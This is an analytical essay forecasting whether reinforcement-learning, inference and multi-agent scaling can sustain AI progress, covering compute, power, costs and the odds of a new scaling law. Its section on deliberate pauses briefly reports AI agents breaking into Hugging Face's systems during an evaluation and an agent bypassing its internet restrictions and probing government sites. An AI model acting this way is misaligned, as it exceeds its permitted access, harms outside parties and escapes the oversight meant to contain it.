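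He also argues that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take this impossible millionfold increase. Two earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute, the usual increase from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. Doubling the three orders of magnitude for inference gives six for RL, which is a millionfold. This result is much less certain than the AIME comparison because it multiplies exchange rates measured on different tasks, and one of them comes from a study of board games.

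Even expensive RL can be worth its cost. If a model's training cost, T, is split equally between pretraining and RL, ten times more RL raises it to 5.5T but lets the model reach the same performance with a third of the tokens. If serving the improved model costs S over its lifetime, the total is 5.5T + S, compared with T + 3S for the original model, so the extra RL saves money when S is more than 2.25T. Ord reports that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. Another tenfold increase in RL is harder to justify, since it would multiply a much larger training cost by 9.2.

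### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, spending on inference is often more efficient than spending on RL, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. It disagrees about how reliable the 10,000-fold figure is and how long the high cost of inference lasts.

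The data are thin and come mainly from one company's early reasoning models on one kind of mathematics test. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the slopes are based on a few points, and that outsiders can't see details that often change such trends. The objection about the axis is the weakest, because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 version of Ord's essay, includes a copy of the chart with relative compute marked on it, which confirms the hundredfold range.

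Better RL methods could also steepen the line. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its own RL line, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times more RL compute, the same increase as for inference. The experiment shows that the amount of RL compute needed to match a given increase in inference compute can depend on the training method, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI can double its slope.

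Epoch AI compares the cost of two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rough overall estimate is that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

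Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that the decline will stay this fast. Much of it comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Models below a certain size also probably can't be capable general agents.

Falling costs matter more for how widely people use a capability than for when it first appears. A small model can be trained to copy a large one only after the large one exists. Better chips and faster software also lower costs at the frontier, but applying the full 5- to 10-fold reduction to the newest model would overstate how much extra reasoning it can do for the same money.

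### ScaleRL and its ceiling

The newer method in Epoch AI's example comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of doing RL and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then described each training run with an S-shaped law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

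R is the pass rate on problems kept out of training, C is the RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply it improves.

To test the law, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. They did the same with a larger model called Scout, fitting up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. Both tests show that a curve fitted to the early part of a run can predict the rest of that run. They cover compute increases of 2 and 2.8 times (0.3 and 0.45 orders of magnitude), far less than the ranges in Ord's argument.

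The ceiling limits how far a straight line remains useful. In one set of ScaleRL experiments, B was about 2, which means a run goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain while compute grows only ninefold. A straight line that matches the S-curve at its midpoint reaches the ceiling at 2.7 times the midpoint's compute, where the curve has made 88% of the gain. At twice the midpoint's compute, the line predicts 85% of the gain and the curve 80%, a difference that noise could easily hide.

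However, the law applies to a fixed model and fixed training problems, and developers change both. In the main comparison, ScaleRL's ceiling was a pass rate of 0.61, and repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in that estimate. With a baseline method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. The larger model, Scout, had a much higher ceiling than the smaller one and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

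A ceiling fitted to one training run is a good reason to expect that run to level off, but a poor reason to expect the whole field to, because the industry's trend line connects the best points of many runs with different ceilings. To predict that line, a forecaster has to estimate how fast developers can improve their base models, methods and training problems, which can't be inferred from a single S-curve.

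### What later RL studies add

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both laws, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

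Both laws follow from a simplified account of how RL changes the strategies a model uses. Each is a good approximation over a limited range, so a close fit gives little reason to prefer one law over the other when extrapolating far beyond the fitted data.

Another study links the gains from RL to pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

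If this holds at the frontier, Ord's RL slope would improve when developers resume the pretraining growth that stalled after GPT-4. Under Shen and colleagues' fitted law for chess, the share of compute allocated to RL rises slowly with the budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The percentages may be quite different for frontier models, but the result suggests that once RL has caught up, the best plan is to expand pretraining and RL together.

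People disagree about how much room RL has left partly because they disagree about whether it can help a model solve problems that the base model couldn't solve even with many attempts. Cheng and colleagues most often found that RL helped models solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On one reasoning task, BoxNet, RL improved both, raising the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On Shen and colleagues' hardest chess puzzles, RL brought out good moves that the model had almost never considered, but it also reinforced bad ones. Neither study shows that the base model sets a fixed limit, but both suggest that RL alone doesn't reliably widen the range of problems a model can solve.

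Companies have published less about RL on frontier models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the share of training problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose log-linearly with RL steps, as did the share solved at the first attempt. Accuracy on unseen tasks also improved smoothly. Meta also reports that, at one stage, a penalty on thinking time made the model solve problems with far fewer tokens, which supports Epoch AI's view that RL doesn't always require longer answers. These results come from Meta's own charts of its own product. They show that log-linear gains can occur at this scale, but not how many more factors of ten the gains will last.

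In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made the longest successful RL prediction in this group. They used small training runs in the games Starpilot and Craftax to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. Elo ratings, which they calculated from how often one agent outscored another, extrapolated well, but average game scores did not. The ratings rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a 224-point advantage means winning about 78% of the time.

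These agents were not language models, so their slopes can't be used to forecast the next chatbot. The result is more useful as a warning that predictability can depend on the choice of scale, because the same progress was predictable on one scale and irregular on another. Even in Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue against assuming that every RL environment has a scaling law.

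The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the RL compute budget, then stops growing. Khatri and colleagues found little effect when they varied the number of attempts between 8 and 32 and kept the total batch fixed. Poor settings could make returns seem to fade early, but tuning the number of attempts probably isn't the main source of further gains.

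### Epoch AI's forecast of the catch-up

OpenAI increased the compute it used for RL tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that, at about that rate, RL compute would reach the frontier of total training compute within perhaps a year. It could then grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

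It is uncertain how much compute RL scaling started from. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* repeats an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on RL for its R1 model, which Epoch AI converts to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining. But Khatri and colleagues give only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. The largest training runs in 2025 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2.2 orders of magnitude above the R1 estimate. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about nine months.

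The compute forecast seems to have been right for at least one company, since xAI's chart suggests that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute for Grok 4 two months after the forecast. The possible slowdown in capability has not clearly appeared. METR's measured horizons kept rising into spring 2026, until its tasks became too short to measure the best models. Epoch AI had allowed that better data and algorithms might sustain progress after compute growth slowed. No one outside the companies can say how much of the later progress came from those sources.

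RL also needs suitable problems, and Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find or generate enough varied ones. SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta superintelligence* reports that three suppliers of human data and RL environments each have annual recurring revenue above $1 billion. This makes an immediate shortage less likely, but spending is a poor measure of how much models learn from the tasks developers buy. Problems with checkable answers may remain much easier to produce than realistic month-long projects.

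### Limits that no scaling law includes

A scaling law predicts the effect of more compute if a developer gets it. Chips, electricity, money and decisions to stop training determine whether the developer does. At Nesov's rate, the compute of a frontier training system grows 3.55-fold in one year and 12.6-fold in two.

**Chips and capital.** Spending is growing quickly, but more slowly than frontier training systems. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports that sales at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose 106% in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' planned investment 77% above the previous year's. If frontier training systems are to grow 3.55-fold in a year while investment grows 1.77-fold, each dollar has to provide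 twice as much training compute, or a larger share of the money has to go to the largest systems. Two more years of 77% growth would take these companies' investment to about $2.3 trillion a year. Investors might pay that if revenue keeps pace, but forecasters who assume this should state the assumption.

**Power.** Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. A site with 12.6 times its compute would need almost 12 gigawatts with today's chips, or about 4 gigawatts if new chips were three times as energy-efficient. Companies can also spread training over several sites. Because new sites take years to build, announced construction is a better guide to 2028 than the trend line.

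**Deliberate pauses.** During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on RL training intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

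OpenAI paused more work in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that OpenAI will resume when it is confident it has additional safeguards.

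The effect of such a pause depends heavily on its length. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months and no progress is recovered later, losing two weeks lowers the final horizon by about 9%, while losing six months cuts two-year growth from about 115-fold to 35-fold. With seven-month doublings, losing six months cuts it from 11-fold to 6-fold. Some of the loss is recoverable, because new chips keep arriving and researchers can work on other things. But these pauses affected RL and tool use, which have contributed much of the recent progress. One serious incident could also lead several companies to stop at once.

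### Counting the remaining orders of magnitude

A rough estimate of the room left needs only a few inputs, and most of the work lies in choosing them honestly.

The first step is to estimate how much total training compute will grow. At Nesov's rate, it grows 12.6-fold in two years, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. If shortages or pauses halve that to 0.55 orders of magnitude, it grows 3.55-fold.

**2. RL could also take a larger share of training compute.** If its share rises from s₀ to s₁ while total training compute grows by a factor of G, RL compute grows by log₁₀(G·s₁/s₀) orders of magnitude. The table assumes that RL's share could eventually reach 80%, which is a generous upper limit.

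| RL's share today | Room if total grows 12.6-fold | Room if total grows 3.55-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 orders of magnitude | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, as it did between o1 and o3, while total training compute grew at Nesov's rate, RL would go from 10% to 80% of the total in about four and a half months. Starting from 50%, it would get there in one month. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total. The 50% row is probably the most accurate for the leading companies, given the Grok 4 chart and the year that has passed since, though none of them has published its share.

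**3. Converting RL into inference.** By Ord's rule, scaling up RL compute by 1.3 orders of magnitude gives about the same improvement as scaling up inference by 0.65 orders of magnitude, which means using about 4.5 times as many tokens. A forecaster who expects better RL methods or better base models can use a more favourable conversion rate, but should not then count the same improvement again as general algorithmic progress.

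**4. Estimate how much more inference people will buy.** Tokens per task can grow because customers spend more on each task and because tokens get cheaper, and the two effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that over two years customers come to spend ten times more on the hardest tasks, while the price of a frontier model's tokens halves each year. Tokens per task could then grow 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. A company can afford that much inference for a benchmark sooner than for millions of customers, so forecasters should specify which they mean.

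**5. The remaining room can be compared with what the trend has already used.** Ord's millionfold growth in RL is equivalent to three orders of magnitude of inference, and reasoning about 30 times longer adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5. The example above leaves about half that, 2.25 (0.65 + 1.6). If the number of doublings also halved, the time horizon would grow about 11-fold over two years instead of 115-fold, close to the result of going back to seven-month doublings.

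The inference assumption has the largest effect on this result. If customers spend no more per task than today, inference per task can grow only as token prices fall, and the same calculation gives less than fourfold growth. If RL is still only 10% of training compute, growth rises to about 16-fold. The method also attributes all past growth to RL and inference, so it exaggerates the slowdown to the extent that better algorithms, data and pretraining contributed and can keep contributing.

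## Estimating the chance of another scaling law

Present forms of scaling might raise the time horizon about 11-fold in two years, whereas the fast trend since 2024 would raise it about 115-fold. A new scaling law could make up some of that roughly tenfold difference. Forecasters have to estimate the chance of finding one from past discoveries, the effort going into research and the candidates already known.

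### What would count as a new law

Researchers and commentators use the term loosely, so it helps to set a standard before looking at any candidate. A forecaster can reasonably ask for five things:

1. An input that developers can measure and increase, such as compute, agents or training problems.
2. Smooth gains while that input grows by at least two orders of magnitude.
3. A successful prediction well beyond the range used to fit the curve.
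4. Gains across many kinds of task, including some that developers did not train for.
5. Room to increase the input much further at a price somebody will pay.

Pretraining met all five criteria. RL has a weaker public record. OpenAI's charts cover four orders of magnitude of RL compute on one mathematics competition, but the published predictions for language models extend the compute by less than a factor of three. RL still appears to have changed the trend, and anyone who had waited for it to meet every criterion would have recognised it too late. It is therefore better to score a candidate against the criteria than to require it to meet them all.

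A new scaling law also differs from a technique that reduces the compute needed under an existing law. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that if higher quality takes exponentially more compute, it still does after a year of better algorithms, although every level of quality then takes about a third as much. In the basic formula, L = E + A·C^(−a), such a technique lowers A but leaves the exponent a unchanged, whereas a new law would raise a or add another input with its own curve. With compute growing fivefold a year, a threefold saving equals about eight months of growth, and developers get it once.

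However, a steady supply of techniques can sustain a trend without a new scaling law. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, which contributes about three quarters as many orders of magnitude as compute does. The 11-fold estimate came from RL and inference alone, so some of the missing factor may come from ordinary algorithmic progress.

### Precedents from chips and aircraft

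People who expect another law often point to computer chips. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so manufacturers could run each generation of chips faster without overheating. This stopped holding in the mid-2000s. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, have been flat since 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk. Manufacturers instead put more cores, or separate processing units, on each chip, and the number of operations a GPU can perform per second kept doubling roughly every two years.

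The replacement was only partial. Extra cores do little for a program that must run its steps one after another. The cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, grew 30-fold over 20 years while computing speed grew 90,000-fold. Extrapolating operations per second in 2004 would have given a forecast that was about right, whereas a forecast of clock speed would have been badly wrong. AI progress could continue unevenly too, with scores on checkable problems still rising while other abilities stall.

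Forecasts about chips also show how easily a careful analyst can underestimate workarounds. Soon after GPT-4's release, Asterisk calculated that training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 if memory remained the bottleneck and training runs could not get much longer. By 2025, the largest runs had used more than five times GPT-4's compute.

Aircraft are a less encouraging precedent. New types of engine kept raising the airspeed record until no new type followed. Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that well-informed people could have predicted this, because an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last engine type and an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for the next. AI companies clearly will pay to find another scaling law, but no engineer can yet calculate whether one exists.

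Both examples come from fields that people remember because they improved for so long. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies for lack of improvement, and hardly anyone cites those as precedents for AI. Precedent shows that a new method can take over as an old one fades, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### Money, researchers and help from AI

Companies have a large financial incentive to find another scaling law. They already plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and a method that turned another hundredfold increase in compute into capability would help to justify that spending. They therefore fund many researchers and experiments to look for one.

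However, researchers tend to find the easy things first. DeepMind's Go systems combined RL with heavy computation years before o1, so language model developers had a proven idea to borrow, although making it work with language was still hard. If few such ideas remain, the next discovery will take more effort than the last, and growth in research spending may only keep the rate of discovery constant.

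AI systems might make another scaling law more likely by doing some of the research, but their measured effect on the number of experiments has been modest so far. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments takes roughly a thousand times the tokens. These figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the number of experiments doesn't measure whether researchers are choosing better ones.

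Models of AI-driven research often assume much higher returns. According to Naam, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually describe the returns to extra workers with a parameter λ, where N workers get N^λ times as much done as one worker in the same time. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* quotes Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Doubling the number of agents would then make the work only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, doubts that such groups will soon make AI research 100 times faster but does not rule out a factor of three.

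Naam concludes that the feedback from AI to AI research is still five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. However, finding a new scaling law does not require self-sustaining feedback. Even doubling the pace of research would considerably raise the chance of finding one over two years, if the speedup applied to finding new methods as well as to tuning old ones.

### What happened in 2024

The most persuasive precedent for another scaling law is the recent arrival of RL and inference scaling. They came just as people were beginning to doubt pretraining, and the trend in capability got steeper. An optimist can reasonably say that a well-funded field finds another method when one weakens.

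The timing of o1's release may be less remarkable than it looks. OpenAI released o1-preview two months before the reports of a slowdown. In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor noted in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that o1 had made it easier for companies to admit to trouble with larger models, because they now had something else to offer. So having a replacement may have prompted the admissions, in which case the field did not find the replacement just when it was needed.

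Spending on RL also started unusually low. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Questions about the Future of AI*, cites a remark by Amodei that companies were spending only about $1 million on RL, when the underlying models cost hundreds of millions. Developers could scale up another method as cheaply only if they had spent similarly little on it so far.

The next discovery may also come too late to make much difference within a forecast period. OpenAI released o1-preview eighteen months after GPT-4, and a wait of the same length starting now would take up most of a two-year forecast.

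### Insiders who want something new

Several prominent researchers think the present approach needs replacing. Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In 2024 he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s (quoted by Narayanan and colleagues), so his dates are a poor basis for estimating how often discoveries occur. He has said more consistently that researchers need new ideas, but he gives no timetable.

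Altman has bet that there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs, the older networks they replaced in language models. He suggested using AI to look for it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, sees this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, because Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence. Marcus also sees it as part of a wider loss of faith in pure scaling among technology executives.

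Marcus is right that Altman now expects a large gain from something other than size. But a better architecture could exist while the current one keeps improving with scale, and in the quoted remark Altman does not say that scaling has stopped working. His bet gives some support to the idea that another scaling law is coming, though he did not claim to have found the architecture. Narayanan and colleagues give a good reason not to put much weight on such predictions, for or against. They argue that industry leaders changed their story about scaling within weeks and know little more about its future than outsiders do.

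Some researchers have acted on their doubts about scaling by changing jobs. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs to pursue what he considers a better route to human-level AI. Other startups are pursuing world models, which learn how actions lead to consequences, or RL that relies less on human text. These departures broaden the search, which should raise the chance of a discovery somewhat, but they are weak evidence that scaling is failing. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

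### Many agents at once

Of the candidates for another scaling law, groups of cooperating agents, often called swarms, have the most data. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. According to Naam, the run lasted 88 hours.

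Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, expected that people would have to design these groups much as they design companies. He writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong, because the models learned to organise the work themselves. This supports the optimists, since trained ability may avoid the poor scaling of hand-built structure.

Useful cooperation still might not follow a scaling law. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured the returns from 1 to 100 agents on 12 long tasks, from writing faster code for GPUs to formal proofs. Each agent ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt so that only the best counted. They compared three ways of using the same number of agents:

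- **Independent agents.** The best score rose quickly and then flattened. On every task, 20 agents had already delivered 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100.
- **One large team.** All the agents shared a forum. On the four tasks with very large teams, scores fell between 64 and 100 agents.
- **Separate teams of ten.** This arrangement kept improving for longest. With 100 agents, it beat independent agents by 27% on average and beat the single large team on all four tasks.

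A simple model explains most of the pattern. Suppose the scores of separate attempts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is μ + σ·a_N, where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Working in teams raises μ, and running more teams raises a_N, though the gain from each additional team shrinks quickly.

| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
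|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, this curve bends downwards, which is less favourable than the straight lines for RL and inference. The normal distribution fit some tasks poorly, but the model still correctly predicted whether teams would beat independent agents on 9 of the 12 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were high and varied little, so running more copies added little. Stronger models may therefore gain less from repetition, except on tasks that are still hard for them.

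Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, come closer to meeting the prediction criterion. They studied models that answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. If ρ is the correlation between answers, N agents provide only as much independent evidence as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ fixed at 0.5, even an unlimited number of agents counts as only two independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna let ρ vary with group size N, as c·N^(−β), and fitted c and β to results from groups of up to five agents. The formula then predicted the results for groups of up to 30 with an average error of 12% or less. It usually predicted a ceiling for debating agents. On hard arithmetic word problems, 30 debaters gave about as many distinct answers as 1.8 independent agents would, while 30 agents that never saw one another's answers gave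 about as many as 6.

These were mostly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they were debating rather than dividing up a long project. Mixing models from different families raised the performance ceiling. This agrees with *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), which derives a theoretical limit on the gain from extra agents that depends on how different they are. A company running 10,000 copies of one model would therefore face the lowest limit.

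A second difficulty is that groups use more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude's research tool, whose multi-agent version uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Comparisons at equal cost are much less flattering:

- The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of five team designs on reasoning problems. A single agent with the same compute almost always did at least as well. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, and they helped weaker models more.
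- *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team and a single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of 134 simulated household tasks, even when the team had two to three times the compute.
- *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found that coordination lowers performance when it doesn't suit the task. Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise found that the best number of agents depends on the task.

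Evidence from frontier companies suggests that using more agents mainly makes work faster. According to Understanding AI's summary, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the largest improvement between one agent and ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time. At Ord's values of λ, 100 agents finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours. Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit" for the Navier–Stokes result to the multi-agent method. He also had no evidence that the result needed 10,000 agents, because the comparison would have cost too much to run.

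However, Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams outscored individual agents that had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Context limits may also favour teams on very long projects. Ord points out that GPT-5.6 Sol can hold about a million tokens in its working context. Beyond that, it has to continue from a compressed summary, which probably lowers the return on further reasoning and could make extra agents competitive.

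By the five criteria, swarms have a measurable input and a hundredfold range of published data, but only separate small teams improve steadily across that range, and mostly on tasks that a program can score. Swarms also have limited room to grow, because if OpenAI already runs 10,000 agents, another two orders of magnitude would mean a million agents. Swarm tokens also come out of the same budget as longer reasoning, which the 11-fold estimate already includes. For now it is better to treat swarms as a form of inference scaling that produces results faster, and to count them as a new law only if teams clearly beat a single agent at equal cost as both budgets grow.

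### Environments, experience, data and architecture

The other candidates are harder to score, because the public arguments for them rely more on promise than on measured curves.

| Candidate | Input to measure | Result that would make it look like a new law |
|---|---|---|
| More varied RL environments | Number of distinct environments, at fixed compute | Steady gains on kinds of work absent from training |
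| Learning during use | Hours of experience in a job | Performance keeps rising for months without retraining |
| Synthetic data | Generated tokens per original token | Loss and task results improve as if the text were fresh |
| New architecture | Compute | A steeper curve than the transformer's over two orders of magnitude |

An RL environment is a task with a way of scoring it. Dwarkesh often heard in 2025 that a shortage of environments was holding RL back. A good one has to be realistic, hard to cheat and able to reward partial progress, and suppliers have since built large businesses making them. A greater variety of environments could in principle be a new input, separate from RL compute, but it would have to produce gains outside the training tasks, and the evidence for that is poor. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, great efforts to make RL generalise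 beyond easily checked work have had little success so far. Ord also thinks RL helps mainly with abilities that have checkable rewards and that companies care enough about to train heavily. If so, a thousand more programming environments would extend the present RL curve without adding a new one.

Learning during use could have a larger effect. Current models' weights are fixed once training ends. Pathways AI explains that products imitate learning by storing text files and inserting them into the model's context when needed, often clumsily. A system that updated its weights every night could improve with each month in a job, using experience supplied by its customers. Developers would be starting from almost nothing, as they did with RL. The obstacle is how much experience AI needs. Transformer contrasts the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a learner driver with the more than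 200 million miles that Waymo's driving system has covered. If learning on the job is similarly inefficient, a model would learn very little from a few months in an office.

Synthetic data looks more like an extension of pretraining than a new scaling law. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, good generated text increases D, the number of training tokens. That would help if fresh text runs short around 2028, but it would extend the existing curve rather than steepen it. The evidence on quality is mixed, since Qin and colleagues found paraphrased text less useful for larger models. Narayanan and colleagues suggest video as another source of data and say nobody can call pretraining exhausted until developers have tried many such ideas and failed.

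New architectures have the widest range of possible outcomes. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that summary instead of individual words or pixels. Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, enabled a robot to move objects it had never seen. According to Transformer, planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. To change a forecast for 2028, a new design would have to improve faster with scale than transformers and also catch up with them, despite their years of tuning and investment.

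### A base rate from the past seven years

History offers a starting point that doesn't depend on any one candidate. Suppose new laws arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and researchers found k of them in the seven years since 2019. The expected number in the next two years is 2k/7, and the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−2k/7)

| Discoveries counted since 2019 | What the count might include | Chance of another within two years | Chance within the first year |
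|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RL and inference together | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | RL and inference separately | 44% | 25% |
| 3 | Pretraining as well | 58% | 35% |

Forecasters could dispute every step of this count. RL and inference scaling arrived in the same product, and Ord found that RL helps mostly by letting models use longer reasoning, which favours counting them as one. Counting pretraining is questionable because people start the window around 2019 in response to its success, so the window was certain to include it. A generous forecaster could add swarms, which would bring the count to four discoveries and the chance to 68%, while a stricter one could object that RL has never publicly met the prediction criterion.

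The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting three discoveries since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet showed what large neural networks could do, gives a 35% chance instead of 58%. Two or three events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, so the calculation should allow for uncertainty in the rate. If every order of magnitude for the rate is equally plausible in advance, the chance becomes 1 − (7/9)^k, or 22%, 40% and 53% for k = 1, 2 and 3. Lindy's law also gives 22% for a seven-year-old trend.

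These estimates assume a constant rate of discovery. If AI raised that rate by a factor of 1.6, as it did OpenAI's experiments per researcher, the lowest estimate would rise from 25% to 37%. Brown's threefold speed-up would raise it to 58%. If the remaining ideas were twice as hard to find, the middle estimate would fall from 44% to 25%. These adjustments are about as large as the disagreement over the count.

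### From discovery to effect

A discovery made in 2028 would do little for capability that year. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law for the transformer three years after its introduction in 2017. Reasoning models were scaled up faster. About ten months after o1-preview, xAI was using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Swarms took a similar time to develop. In June 2025, Brown compared AI agents to cavemen because they worked in isolation, and by July 2026 hundreds of agents were organising themselves in the attack on Hugging Face.

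If a new law takes about a year to affect leading models, only discoveries in the first year of the forecast count, and the chances fall to those in the table's last column. Some of those discoveries would still take effect too late to close much of the gap. Suppose the horizon is doubling every seven months and a new law as powerful as RL restores a doubling time of 3.5 months. The law would multiply the final horizon by 3.3 if it took effect with a year left, and by 1.8 with six months left.

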